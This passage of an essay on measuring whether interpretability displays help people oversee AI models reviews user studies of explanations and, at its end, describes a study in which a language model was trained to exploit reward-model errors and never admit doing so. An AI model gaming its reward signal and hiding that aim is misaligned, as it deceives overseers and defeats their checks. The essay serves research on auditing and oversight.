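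The human-complementary value is *R*_X − *R*_AH, where *R*_AH is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation. In this example the reasoner would follow the auditors' verdicts and score −8.4, so the value is 1.2 points. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar point, that AI advice should be valued in combination with what the person already knows.

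The behavioural value is how much the explanation changes people's actual score, here 0.6 points. That is half of the 1.2 points the auditors had been missing, though much less than the theoretic value of 2.8 points.

The panel helps under the bank's payoffs, but it makes auditors slightly worse when they are scored by the percentage of correct verdicts, shown in the last column of the table. By that score, auditors would have done best to approve every model without examining it. Both results are correct, so if a study doesn't state its payoffs, the bank can't tell which result to use.

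In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends calculating the first two values before testing an explanation on people. This takes less work than the test, since the second value requires only a sample of decisions made without the explanation. If either value is small, researchers should find another task.

### What an ideal reasoner can learn from an explanation

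Guo and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the assumption behind the table always holds. Their Proposition 1 concerns any explanation *Z* that software computes from the input *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*. It states that

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*),

so an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation.

The proof relies on the input *x* and the prediction *ŷ* together determining the explanation, whatever the state of the world. Once the reasoner knows *x* and *ŷ*, seeing the explanation therefore can't change their beliefs about the state, so they take the same action. Economists call such a signal a garbling of the original information, meaning that it may lose information but can't add any.

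Explanations can still help, because people are not ideal reasoners. A heatmap might direct a doctor to a shadow on a scan that she would otherwise have missed. But the proposition means that anyone who expects such an explanation to help is assuming that people fail to use some of the information they already have, so it is reasonable to ask what information that is and why the explanation would help people use it.

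The condition is plausible when the uncertain state lies outside the model. Suppose a clerk uses one fixed model to help decide whether a borrower will repay. An ideal reasoner who knows that model can compute the heatmap for any application, so the heatmap adds no information about the borrower beyond what is in the application.

In an audit, however, the uncertain state is a property of the model. The software computes the panel from the internals of the model the auditor is examining, and she doesn't know which kind of model it is. Two models can give the same answer word for word while "lender names" is active in only one of them. The explanation then depends on the state even after the input and output are known, so the proof no longer applies.

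In an extreme case, all the loan models behave identically while the auditor questions them. Their answers would leave an ideal reasoner's score at −10, but the panel could raise it by 2.8 points, to −7.2. Overseers most need interpretability tools in this situation, and Proposition 1 doesn't cover it.

The proposition would hold if the model's parameters counted as part of the input, since an ideal reasoner could compute the panel from them. The benchmark would then be the score of someone who can read billions of numbers and understand all their consequences. That score would be a true upper limit, but the bank would learn very little from it about what a good auditor could achieve.

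### Two reanalyses and a simulated audit

Guo and colleagues tried their method on data from two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Heatmaps of influential words raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), similar reviews shown as examples raised it by 0.08, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 0.07. People's unaided decisions had captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for improvement. Since random highlighting also helped, much of the gain from the real heatmaps probably did not come from what they revealed about the model.

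In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues estimate that nearly all of these explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already contained. They argue that doing this analysis beforehand would have predicted the failure.

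Predicting two known results is easier than predicting new ones. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers some better evidence. In an online experiment, people improved more with an AI model that had more human-complementary information than with one that had less. They also improved more when they saw a standard SHAP explanation plus a second explanation based on the value of the information than when they saw SHAP alone.

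Guo and colleagues' third demonstration, modelled on an earlier auditing game, is the closest to the bank's problem. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones, and chose at random which would continue each test prompt. The judge, a language model (Qwen3-14B) rather than a person, saw the prompt, the continuation and between one and five labelled SAE features, and had to say whether the model that wrote the continuation was toxic.

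| SAE features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy over no features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Guo and colleagues estimate that three features already contained nearly all the useful information. They conclude that the judge, Qwen, failed to extract some of it, and suggest training as one remedy. But they did not tell Qwen how many of the models were toxic, how they would score its answers, or which features tended to go with which model. Without that information, Qwen's decisions can't be judged faulty by Hullman, Kale and Hartline's standard.

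The instructions also cast Qwen as a "model security analyst" only when it saw features, which might have affected its answers. This can't explain the increase from one feature to five, because those instructions differed only in the features. Qwen had also written the feature labels, so the experiment shows how well one language model uses its own labels. Human auditors might do much better or worse.

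In this audit, too, the state is a property of the model. Guo and colleagues chose the model at random for each prompt, so the prompt alone contains no information about which model it was. With *X* as the prompt, *R*_X should equal *R*∅, and the theoretic value as they define it should be zero. They report a positive value because of how they estimate it. To avoid overfitting, they group similar cases by explanation and prediction, then subdivide the groups by input. Their estimate therefore counts anything the features or the continuation reveal about the model as information in the prompt.

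The resulting benchmark is still a sensible target for a judge who sees all three, but the bank can't use it to measure how much the features add to a transcript. That would require *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) − *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*), which Proposition 1 sets to zero.

### Simulated users for screening explanations

Researchers can also use software in place of the ideal reasoner to check whether an explanation contains useful information before they recruit participants. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine learning model on what a participant would see, together with the right answers, and then test it on new cases. If the model can't learn to answer correctly from an explanation, people probably can't either.

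Chen and colleagues compared agents with Mechanical Turk workers, 20 for each display, on two questions. The first was whether a model's output would rise if one of its inputs rose. The second was whether a model's training data contained the missing-value fault from Kaur and colleagues' study. The figures below are for the largest amounts of data the agents received.

| Display | Rising output: agent | Rising output: people | Data fault: agent | Data fault: people |
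|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the only useful explanation for the first question but helped little with the second, where SHAP and the GAM did well. This is good evidence for specifying the decision first, since a general ranking of the three would have misled someone working on one of the two questions. The agents also identified the explanations that helped people, but they answered far more accurately than people did. Chen and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and against relying on small differences between agents.

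The data fault, like a hidden objective, is a property of the model and its training, and explanations helped considerably more than inputs and predictions alone. This result fits the objection to Proposition 1 but doesn't prove it, because the fault also alters the predictions, and an ideal reasoner might have detected it from those.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (2023) compared simulated agents with an existing user study of fraud detection. Neither the simulation nor the user study found a significant difference between three explanation methods. The researchers took this agreement as further support for running simulations before expensive user studies, but it is weak support because samples this small could have missed a difference. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, considers it unrealistic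 to replace people with simulations yet, because factors such as cognitive biases also affect people's decisions.

Guo and colleagues add that an agent trained on explanations measures only what an explanation reveals directly, whereas an explanation can also help by making people look again at the input. To train an agent to recognise hidden objectives, the bank would also need many models that it knows have them. An auditor needs fewer examples because she already knows why a feature called "lender names" might be suspicious, so the panel could be useful to her even if the agent fails.

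### Audits without a fixed list of faults

This assumes that someone can list the states and the payoffs. An auditor exploring an unfamiliar model often can't, because she is trying to find out what could be wrong with it. Guo and colleagues describe auditing as a decision problem in which the auditor names the bias in a model's training data and scores a point if she is right. But their version requires a list of possible biases, and the most worrying objective might not be on it.

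Uncertain payoffs are the easier half of this problem. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value of information for every probability at which an overseer might switch from one action to the other, then taking the lowest result. This is too strict as they define it, because the lowest value is zero for any display that always leaves some doubt. The panel, for example, is worthless both to a bank that would hold back any model with more than a 2% chance of a hidden objective and to one that would accept a 40% chance. A narrower range is more informative. If the bank knows only that holding a model back loses between 5 and 30 points, it can still calculate that the panel is worth between 0.2 and 5.4 points per model.

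A bank can also use broader states instead of listing every objective. Even after an open-ended audit, someone has to release the model or hold it back, and "has a harmful objective of some kind" is enough to score that decision. But a bank can't supply the real-world joint distribution, because nobody knows how often real hidden objectives occur or which features accompany them. The benchmarks are therefore exact only for the models in the study. Hullman and colleagues call any extrapolation from a controlled experiment to the real world "a leap of faith".

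They don't object to exploratory studies either, as long as the researchers describe what people did without judging how well they decided. Exploratory studies can even help specify the decision for a later experiment. The bank could watch auditors at work to learn which faults they look for and which mistakes they most want to avoid, then include these in the experiment's instructions.

A harder case is an explanation that changes what people care about. A reader of Hullman's blog post imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. The explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, and some students who learn this might enrol out of indignation. If decisions are measured by regret, the explanation has made theirs worse. Hullman agreed that a full account should cover cases in which researchers have specified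 the wrong decision problem. At the bank, an auditor searching for a hidden preference for one lender might notice that "reassurance" activates strongly whenever a borrower mentions debt. The bank may well decide that it doesn't want such a model, even though this doesn't fit its definition of a hidden objective. Under a score fixed in advance, the panel would get no credit for the discovery.

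## Do results on simple tasks predict results on realistic ones?

Much of the disagreement between the three camps is about whether the displays that do best on simple tasks also do best on realistic ones, which researchers can measure. If they do, the bank can compare panels using volunteers and pay for very few audits. If they don't, the bank can learn little from good results with volunteers, however carefully the researchers collected them. To find out, researchers have to test the same displays on both kinds of task, and few have done so.

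### Judging the fat content of meals

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They simulated an AI system that looks at a photograph of a meal and decides whether fat makes up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients. The system was right 75% of the time and gave one of two kinds of explanation with each decision. An inductive explanation showed four other plates that the system had categorised as similar. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients the system had recognised. One faulty explanation listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

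In the prediction experiment, 183 Mechanical Turk workers saw 24 plates, half with example plates and half with ingredient lists. They also saw the true fat content and predicted what the system would decide, which is forward simulation, as in Hase and Bansal's study. In the decision experiment, 102 workers judged the fat content of the same meals themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw only the system's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation, again half with examples and half with ingredients.

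Workers predicted the system's decision correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the decision experiment, they were right 46% of the time without help, which is no better than guessing. They were right 68% of the time with a recommendation alone and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The two kinds of explanation again did about equally well overall, but when the system was wrong, workers who saw example plates were more likely to overrule it.

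| | Prediction: examples | Prediction: ingredients | Decision: examples | Decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the system was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Workers who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Workers who trusted this kind more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |

Someone who had run only the prediction experiment would have reported that the two kinds of explanation were equally informative and that people preferred the examples. In the decision experiment, people preferred the ingredients, but these left more errors uncorrected, which suggests that the examples are safer. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

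The accuracy results did not reverse between the experiments, though. Overall accuracy was tied in both, but the decision experiment showed a 15-point difference on the system's errors that had no counterpart in the prediction experiment. The experiments also differed in more than the task. Workers in the decision experiment didn't see the true fat content, and the explanations they saw stated the system's recommendation.

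The prediction task had a weakness of the kind Hullman and her colleagues look for. Workers knew the true fat content, so anyone who assumed the system was always right would have scored about 75%, well above the 64% that people achieved. The scores may reflect how often workers expected the system to be wrong more than what they learnt from the explanations. A better prediction task might have shown a difference between the two kinds of explanation.

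### Why a prediction task might mislead

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because a prediction task forces people to attend to the explanation. People avoid effortful thinking when they can. A volunteer who has to predict whether the bank's model will recommend the suspect lender will look at the panel, because the question is about the model. But an auditor can form a view from the model's answers without opening the panel.

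This would also explain the change in preference. In the prediction experiment, 61% of workers said the ingredient lists needed more thought. People who had to study the explanations may have preferred the examples because they took less thought. When people could ignore the explanations, the lists required no extra effort, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many workers accepted the recommendation without checking the list. They add that a list that looks demanding may make a system seem more competent.

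Some support comes from a third study, in which 11 people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, so their views resembled those of the workers who had made predictions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people attend to them. If so, asking people to think aloud during realistic work, as Saraiya and colleagues did to count insights, makes the work less realistic.

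But the 11 were mostly graduate students, so they may have differed from Mechanical Turk workers for other reasons. None of the three studies reports a measure of attention, such as how long people looked at an explanation. A cleaner test would keep the decision task and make half the workers answer a question about the explanation before they decide. If forced attention is the cause, that half's preferences should move towards the examples.

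The mechanism may also matter less when people audit a model than when they judge meals. An auditor's job is to examine the model, so she has more reason to study the panel than someone guessing the fat in a slice of cake. But she will have many answers to review, and the less time she has for each, the more she resembles the workers in the decision experiment.

### Fraud detection, twice

Researchers have also compared a fairly realistic study with a more realistic one. Both studies concern a large online merchant whose model scores each order's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The merchant approves most orders below 500 automatically and declines those above 617, while human analysts review those in between. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues had three of these analysts review real orders with and without explanations of the score. They attributed a significant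 increase in accuracy to the explanations.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, returned to the same merchant and the same three analysts with orders the analysts had not seen. They kept the three explanation methods, LIME, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees), but changed much of the rest of the experiment. Each display listed the six inputs that most affected the score, colored green or red by the direction of their effect.

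| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy and related rates | Percent dollar regret, plus time |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random inputs; irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the time of the order |
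| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about the explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes |

Percent dollar regret is the share of the possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. Approving a legitimate order worth *v* earns the merchant 4*v*, made up of the sale and an expected 3*v* from the customer's future purchases. Wrongly declining it loses 0.8*v*. Half of such customers don't pay another way, which loses 0.5*v* on average, and one in ten never returns, which loses another 0.3*v*. Approving a fraudulent order loses 3*v*, because the merchant gives up the goods, repays the card's owner and risks attracting more fraud. So

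regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders).

Suppose an analyst reviews ten orders of $100, one of them fraudulent, and makes one mistake. She is 90% accurate whichever order she gets wrong, but the revenue she loses depends on the mistake. The possible revenue is 4 × $900 = $3,600. Declining a legitimate order loses $80 of this, or 2.2%, while approving the fraudulent one loses $300, or 8.3%. If the fraudulent order had been for $1,000, approving it would have lost 83%, with her accuracy still at 90%.

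Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that when an analyst escalates an order, the senior analyst decides it correctly but takes ten minutes. An analyst could therefore reduce her regret to zero by escalating every order, so regret is only meaningful alongside the time taken.

| Shown with the order details | Regret | Mean time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
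| Nothing | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
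| Score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy and the worst regret. They declined fewer legitimate orders than with the score alone but also caught less fraud. When only 15% of orders are fraudulent, accuracy depends mostly on the legitimate ones. An analyst who approved every order would be 85% accurate, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average, her regret would be about 13%.

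None of the explanations significantly changed regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone, and the random inputs did about as well as the real explanations. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by about 16 and 14 seconds an order. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision more often with real explanations than with the score alone, by over ten percentage points. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, what people said about the explanations did not reliably predict how they used them.

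LIME's poor regret is also weaker evidence against LIME than it looks. If every order had been worth the same, the rates in the table would imply regret of about 9.7% with LIME and 9.1% with the score alone. Most of the reported gap therefore seems to come from the value of the orders the analysts got wrong. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so a few expensive ones could have caused most of the gap.

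### Which change removed the benefit

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial design choices can lead to misleading results about an explanation's usefulness. But they changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

The new measure probably isn't why the explanations showed no significant benefit, since Amarasinghe and colleagues also calculated accuracy and found none there either. The measure did matter for the risk score itself, which raised accuracy by about six points without appreciably improving regret. The option to escalate can't account for much of the result, since analysts who had the score escalated only 1 to 3% of orders. The placebo conditions changed what researchers could conclude from a benefit, but they are very unlikely to have removed one.

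The fraud rate is a more likely cause. Reviewers may behave differently when fraud is rare, so a display that helps them when half the orders are fraudulent may not help at 15%. The lower rate also gave the second study less data on fraud. Jesus and colleagues had about 150 fraudulent orders in each explanation condition, twice as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues, despite using fewer orders altogether. The second study could therefore have missed a real but modest benefit, which would explain some of the difference between the studies.

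The sequence of the conditions also makes the results harder to interpret. With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues could randomly assign orders to conditions, but not analysts. The analysts worked first with the order details, then with the score, then with each explanation, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Practice should have made them faster in the later conditions, so it can't explain why explanations slowed them down. But TreeSHAP was also the first unfamiliar material they had to read, and Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that by the end the analysts may have learnt to ignore unhelpful explanations. The original benefit might also have been due to chance.

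Researchers could narrow this down with fairly little work. If the records include the value of each order, they could calculate dollar regret for Jesus and colleagues' original decisions without new participants. They could then repeat the study at both fraud rates, with everything else the same.

These two studies complicate the case for realistic tasks. Jesus and colleagues used professional analysts and real orders, and described their study as application-grounded. Most people would have called it realistic, yet its main result did not hold when the task was made closer to the actual job. Researchers also disagree about what counts as realistic. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues' work as an example of research on participants who are easy to recruit but lack expertise, although Buçinca and colleagues regard their own decision task as the realistic one.

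### Automatic scores and human performance

Tests that involve no people are even simpler, and two teams have checked whether scores on them predict how well people do. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label.

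Nguyen and colleagues then scored the heatmaps with three common measures of how well they pick out the labelled object. One measure, the pointing game, counts a heatmap as correct if its most intense point lies inside a box a person drew around the object. The correlations between these scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. Kim and colleagues had found a similar result in their bird study.

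These figures probably understate the true relationship. Nguyen and colleagues compared individual images, and as few as two participants judged each image with a given heatmap. Accuracy based on so few answers is very noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. They also used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the result doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes, which are where an overseer most needs help. A designer still has little reason to choose a heatmap based on these scores.

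In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and kept about 720 for analysis. The workers studied 15 images over three sessions. They saw the classifier's output for each image and, in most conditions, a heatmap. After each session they predicted the output for seven new images without heatmaps. A heatmap method's usefulness score was the accuracy of workers who had studied with it divided by the accuracy of workers who had never seen heatmaps, combined over the three sessions. A score of 1 means the method gave no benefit.

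Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods on three pairs of classes, and the ranking of the methods changed with the pair. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, GradCAM was the most useful method at 1.34, while the plain gradient scored only 1.06. For a classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, the plain gradient tied for first at 1.13, and GradCAM scored 1.10. For two species of fox that the classifier often confused, no method was better than having no heatmap.

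They compared these results with a measure of faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the classifier uses. For this measure, software deletes the pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important and records how far the classifier's score falls. More faithful heatmaps were no more useful, and if anything slightly less so. Faithfulness alone therefore doesn't make a display helpful, but it still matters, because an overseer who relies on an unfaithful display can be confidently wrong.

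Another automatic score did better. It measures how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, and Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful the more alike the regions were. They suggest this is because a heatmap shows which regions the classifier uses but not what it responds to in them. If the ears are highlighted on both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. This is plausible, but there were only three pairs of classes, and the foxes, for which nothing helped, also had high similarity under every method. Other differences between the pairs could account for much of the correlation.

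Colin and colleagues describe their settings as real-world scenarios, but their workers did forward simulation (predicting a model's output), which is the task that Buçinca and colleagues warn against. Colin's study therefore shows that a common automatic score doesn't predict success at forward simulation. It doesn't show whether success at forward simulation predicts good oversight, and an automatic score could conceivably predict one without the other.

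### Encoding rankings when the task changes

Visualisation researchers have mostly compared simple tasks with other simple tasks. If a ranking of ways to plot data changes between two short tasks, there is little reason to expect it to hold in an audit. Kim and Heer (2018), in *Assessing Effects of Task and Data Distribution*, compared 12 ways of plotting data with two quantities and one category, such as the price, age and make of used cars. According to *VizNet* (2019), 1,920 Mechanical Turk workers answered 96 questions each. Some workers had to read or compare individual values, and others compared summaries such as averages. The data had between 3 and 20 categories.

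Scatterplots with coloured categories worked well for comparing individual points but poorly for summary tasks with many categories, even though they show both quantities by position, the most accurate encoding in Cleveland and McGill's ranking. This matters for the bank because reading one feature's strength involves a single value, while judging whether "lender names" is unusually active across fifty answers is a summary task.

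Other work supports this. *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021) cites a study that retested the classic rankings of visual encodings with a different task and found that they did not hold. Factors such as the number of distinct values affected performance more than the choice of encoding did. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* tested seven visual properties on accuracy, the number of levels people can tell apart, whether people can read one property without interference from another, and pop-out. The ranking changed substantially from one test to the next.

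The data matter as well. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for the odd one out among several plots. A rainbow colour scale helped only when the odd plot differed from the others in its overall distribution. Designers often can't know in advance what the data will look like, and small design choices may matter as much. To account for all this, researchers would have to test every combination of 7 encodings, 11 tasks, 10 types of data and 10 variations in design detail, or 7,700 in total. The paper recommends that researchers stop running such studies and build models that treat a visualisation as an image.

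That argument goes too far if the aim is to test one panel, because the bank doesn't need a general ranking of encodings. It can run a short test with its own features and designs, and the judgements its auditors make. The argument is still a reason not to choose the panel's format from a published ranking.

### What people notice without a question

Every controlled task tells people what to look for. In *Do You See What I See?*, Quadri, Adorno and colleagues (2024) removed that cue. They took 60 charts from newspapers and government websites, recreated them with different data, and asked 24 people to describe 12 charts each and say what questions the charts could answer. They then inferred what the designers had wanted to convey from the text around the original charts, and compared the 288 responses with it.

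In a study by Quadri and colleagues, only 41% of responses fully matched the chart designer's aim. People are good at judging correlation in a scatterplot when asked to, but the researchers report that participants did not mention it for 65% of scatterplots. (The exact figure is doubtful, because they count 216 scatterplots although participants described only 96.) They conclude that experiments with a set question show what people are able to read from a chart, which doesn't tell us what they will read from it without one.

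An auditor with the panel may be in a similar position. Volunteers may answer well when asked whether "lender names" and "reassurance" tend to rise together, but the auditor has to notice this among ten features without being told which pair to check.

The 41% probably exaggerates the problem, though. Quadri and colleagues removed the titles, captions and annotations that newspapers use to tell readers what to look for. Participants may also have seen a correlation without thinking it worth mentioning. Ten participants gave 92 of the 117 full matches, so the results depended heavily on individual skill or thoroughness. An auditor also has a goal, even if she doesn't know which feature will matter, so her task is somewhere between answering a set question and only describing a chart.

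### Where simple results carried over

Some results from simple tasks did hold up. For bar charts, the descriptions that Quadri and colleagues collected largely agreed with earlier experiments, since people readily mentioned the largest values and read off individual ones. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet study with 11 machine learning researchers, who scored 77% with similar training images and 68% with GradCAM, compared with 76% and 73% for laypeople. Because the sample was very small and the task was the same, this is limited evidence that the result carries over to experts, and it doesn't test whether the result carries over to more realistic work.

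The same study shows that a result can easily fail to carry over to other material. On photographs of dog breeds, laypeople who saw similar training images were right 57% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw only the classifier's confidence, who were right 62% of the time. But the classifier had got two thirds of the test photographs wrong, and half of those had been altered to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues then used the same participants' answers to recalculate the results, leaving out the altered photographs and weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. This time the people who saw similar images did best, better even than the classifier working alone.

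The evidence shows that results on simple tasks can mislead, but not how often. Only Buçinca and colleagues gave people the same two kinds of explanation in both a prediction task and a decision task. The fraud studies compare two realistic designs, and the visualisation experiments mostly compare one short task with another. None of these studies tested a list of SAE features or included a task where people had to find a hidden objective.

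Comparing two displays also can't show much about whether results on simple tasks predict results on realistic ones in general. Even if scores on the two kinds of task were unrelated, the same display would score higher on both in half of all such comparisons. Researchers would need to test perhaps a dozen displays on both kinds of task and check whether the displays rank similarly. This would be very expensive for audits.

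### When a failed test rules a display out

Supporters of controlled tasks can reply that a bad score is still informative, for example when volunteers can't tell the panel's strong features from its weak ones. None of the studies above contradicts this. The argument is stronger because controlled tasks make volunteers pay attention to the panel. If people can't read it even then, it is unlikely to help a busy auditor.

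Results on a simple task predict results on a realistic one only if the simple task tests something the auditor needs. The simple task must also use the kind of data she will see, since the same format can fail with twenty categories and work well with three.

Prediction tasks are much less suitable for ruling displays out, because an overseer can catch a model's mistakes without being able to predict its output. In Buçinca and colleagues' prediction experiment, the example plates had no advantage over the ingredient lists. A designer who dropped the plates because of that result would have lost the explanation that helped people most when the system was wrong.

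## Can a realistic task have a known right answer?

The bank usually can't score an auditor the way it can score volunteers who compare two bars. If she spends a day on a real loan model and reports that it has no hidden objective, nobody knows whether she is right. Years without complaints wouldn't confirm her report, since borrowers may never notice that the model steers them. Some realistic tasks are easier to score. The merchant in the fraud studies eventually learns which orders were fraudulent, so researchers can have analysts review old orders and check their decisions against the known outcomes.

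The usual compromise is for one group of researchers to deliberately train a flaw into a model. Investigators who don't know what the flaw is then examine the model with the tools being tested, and the first group grades their reports. Kaur and colleagues did something similar when they put errors into the census data. Investigators in these tests keep a realistic goal and much of their freedom, but a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself.

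### Biases planted in image classifiers

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated images of two invented animals made of blocks, Peekies and Stretchies. One pair of legs points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. For a narrow range of leg positions, the two animals were equally likely, and in that range the researchers made Stretchies redder and Peekies bluer so that colour would help a classifier tell them apart. Block shape also correlated with the type of animal, but only where the legs already gave the answer. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type.

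A network may not use a bias present in its training data. Sixt and colleagues therefore varied one attribute at a time and measured how the classifier's output changed. A straight-line relationship explained 93% of the variation in the output for leg position, 75% for colour, 31% for block shape and almost none for background or posture. They counted the first three attributes as relevant.

Even here, the right answer depends partly on the measure. Changing the shape of the blocks reversed the classifier's decision in 3.9% of cases, and bending the animal reversed it in 3.6%. Bending didn't push the output in any consistent direction, so calling it irrelevant is defensible, but a participant who called it relevant would also have had some grounds.

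The participants, laypeople with academic degrees, watched tutorial videos and then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues didn't ask whether the classifier was fit for use, because people in their pilot studies approved classifiers they knew were biased. One group saw only a grid of 50 images, sorted by the classifier's confidence for each animal. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are generated images that show how an animal would have to change for the classifier's output to change. The third saw concepts, which are images with highlighted regions that match a recurring pattern in the network's activity.

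In a first study with the grid alone, only 49% of people noticed the colour bias, so a better display could raise that share. The main study recruited 240 people and kept 192.

| Correct answers | Grid of outputs | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
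| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who saw the concepts scored much lower than the 60% they would have got by calling every attribute relevant without looking. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, and many participants couldn't tell whether it referred to the colour, the shape or the legs.

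Overall, the counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the grid. They helped people find the colour bias, which was the hard one to find, but they also led more people to wrongly think the background mattered. The generated images changed the background very slightly, and 12 of the 21 people who noticed this concluded that it was relevant. If missing a bias is worse than suspecting a harmless attribute, as it would be for most overseers, the counterfactuals look better than they do in the overall scores.

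Participants in this study had a list of five attributes to check, but overseers seldom have such a list. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tampered with datasets so that models learned to rely on spurious signals, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but are unrelated to the task. They randomly divided practitioners into two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. They conclude that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible signal if the practitioner knows about the signal beforehand. They also compared explanations from tampered and normal models by computer, without assuming that anyone knew the signal, and the methods they tried could not conclusively detect the tampering.

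*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this for some explanation methods and proposes a score for comparing methods when nobody knows the signal in advance. A good score would mean that the explanation contains the evidence, but not that a person would notice it.

The instructions to auditors therefore matter a great deal. If the bank tells them to look for favouritism towards a lender, its study will test whether the panel can confirm a suspicion, which is much easier than finding out what is wrong. The bank can still tell them how common hidden objectives are among the test models, as Hullman and her colleagues would want, without saying what those objectives might be.

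### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit very like the bank's. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second AI model that imitates human judgement to score the chatbot's answers. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used training documents to teach a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

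The model then exploited errors that it had only read about, so the researchers could be fairly confident that it was trying to get high scores from reward models and had not just learned 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit that it was trying to get high scores.

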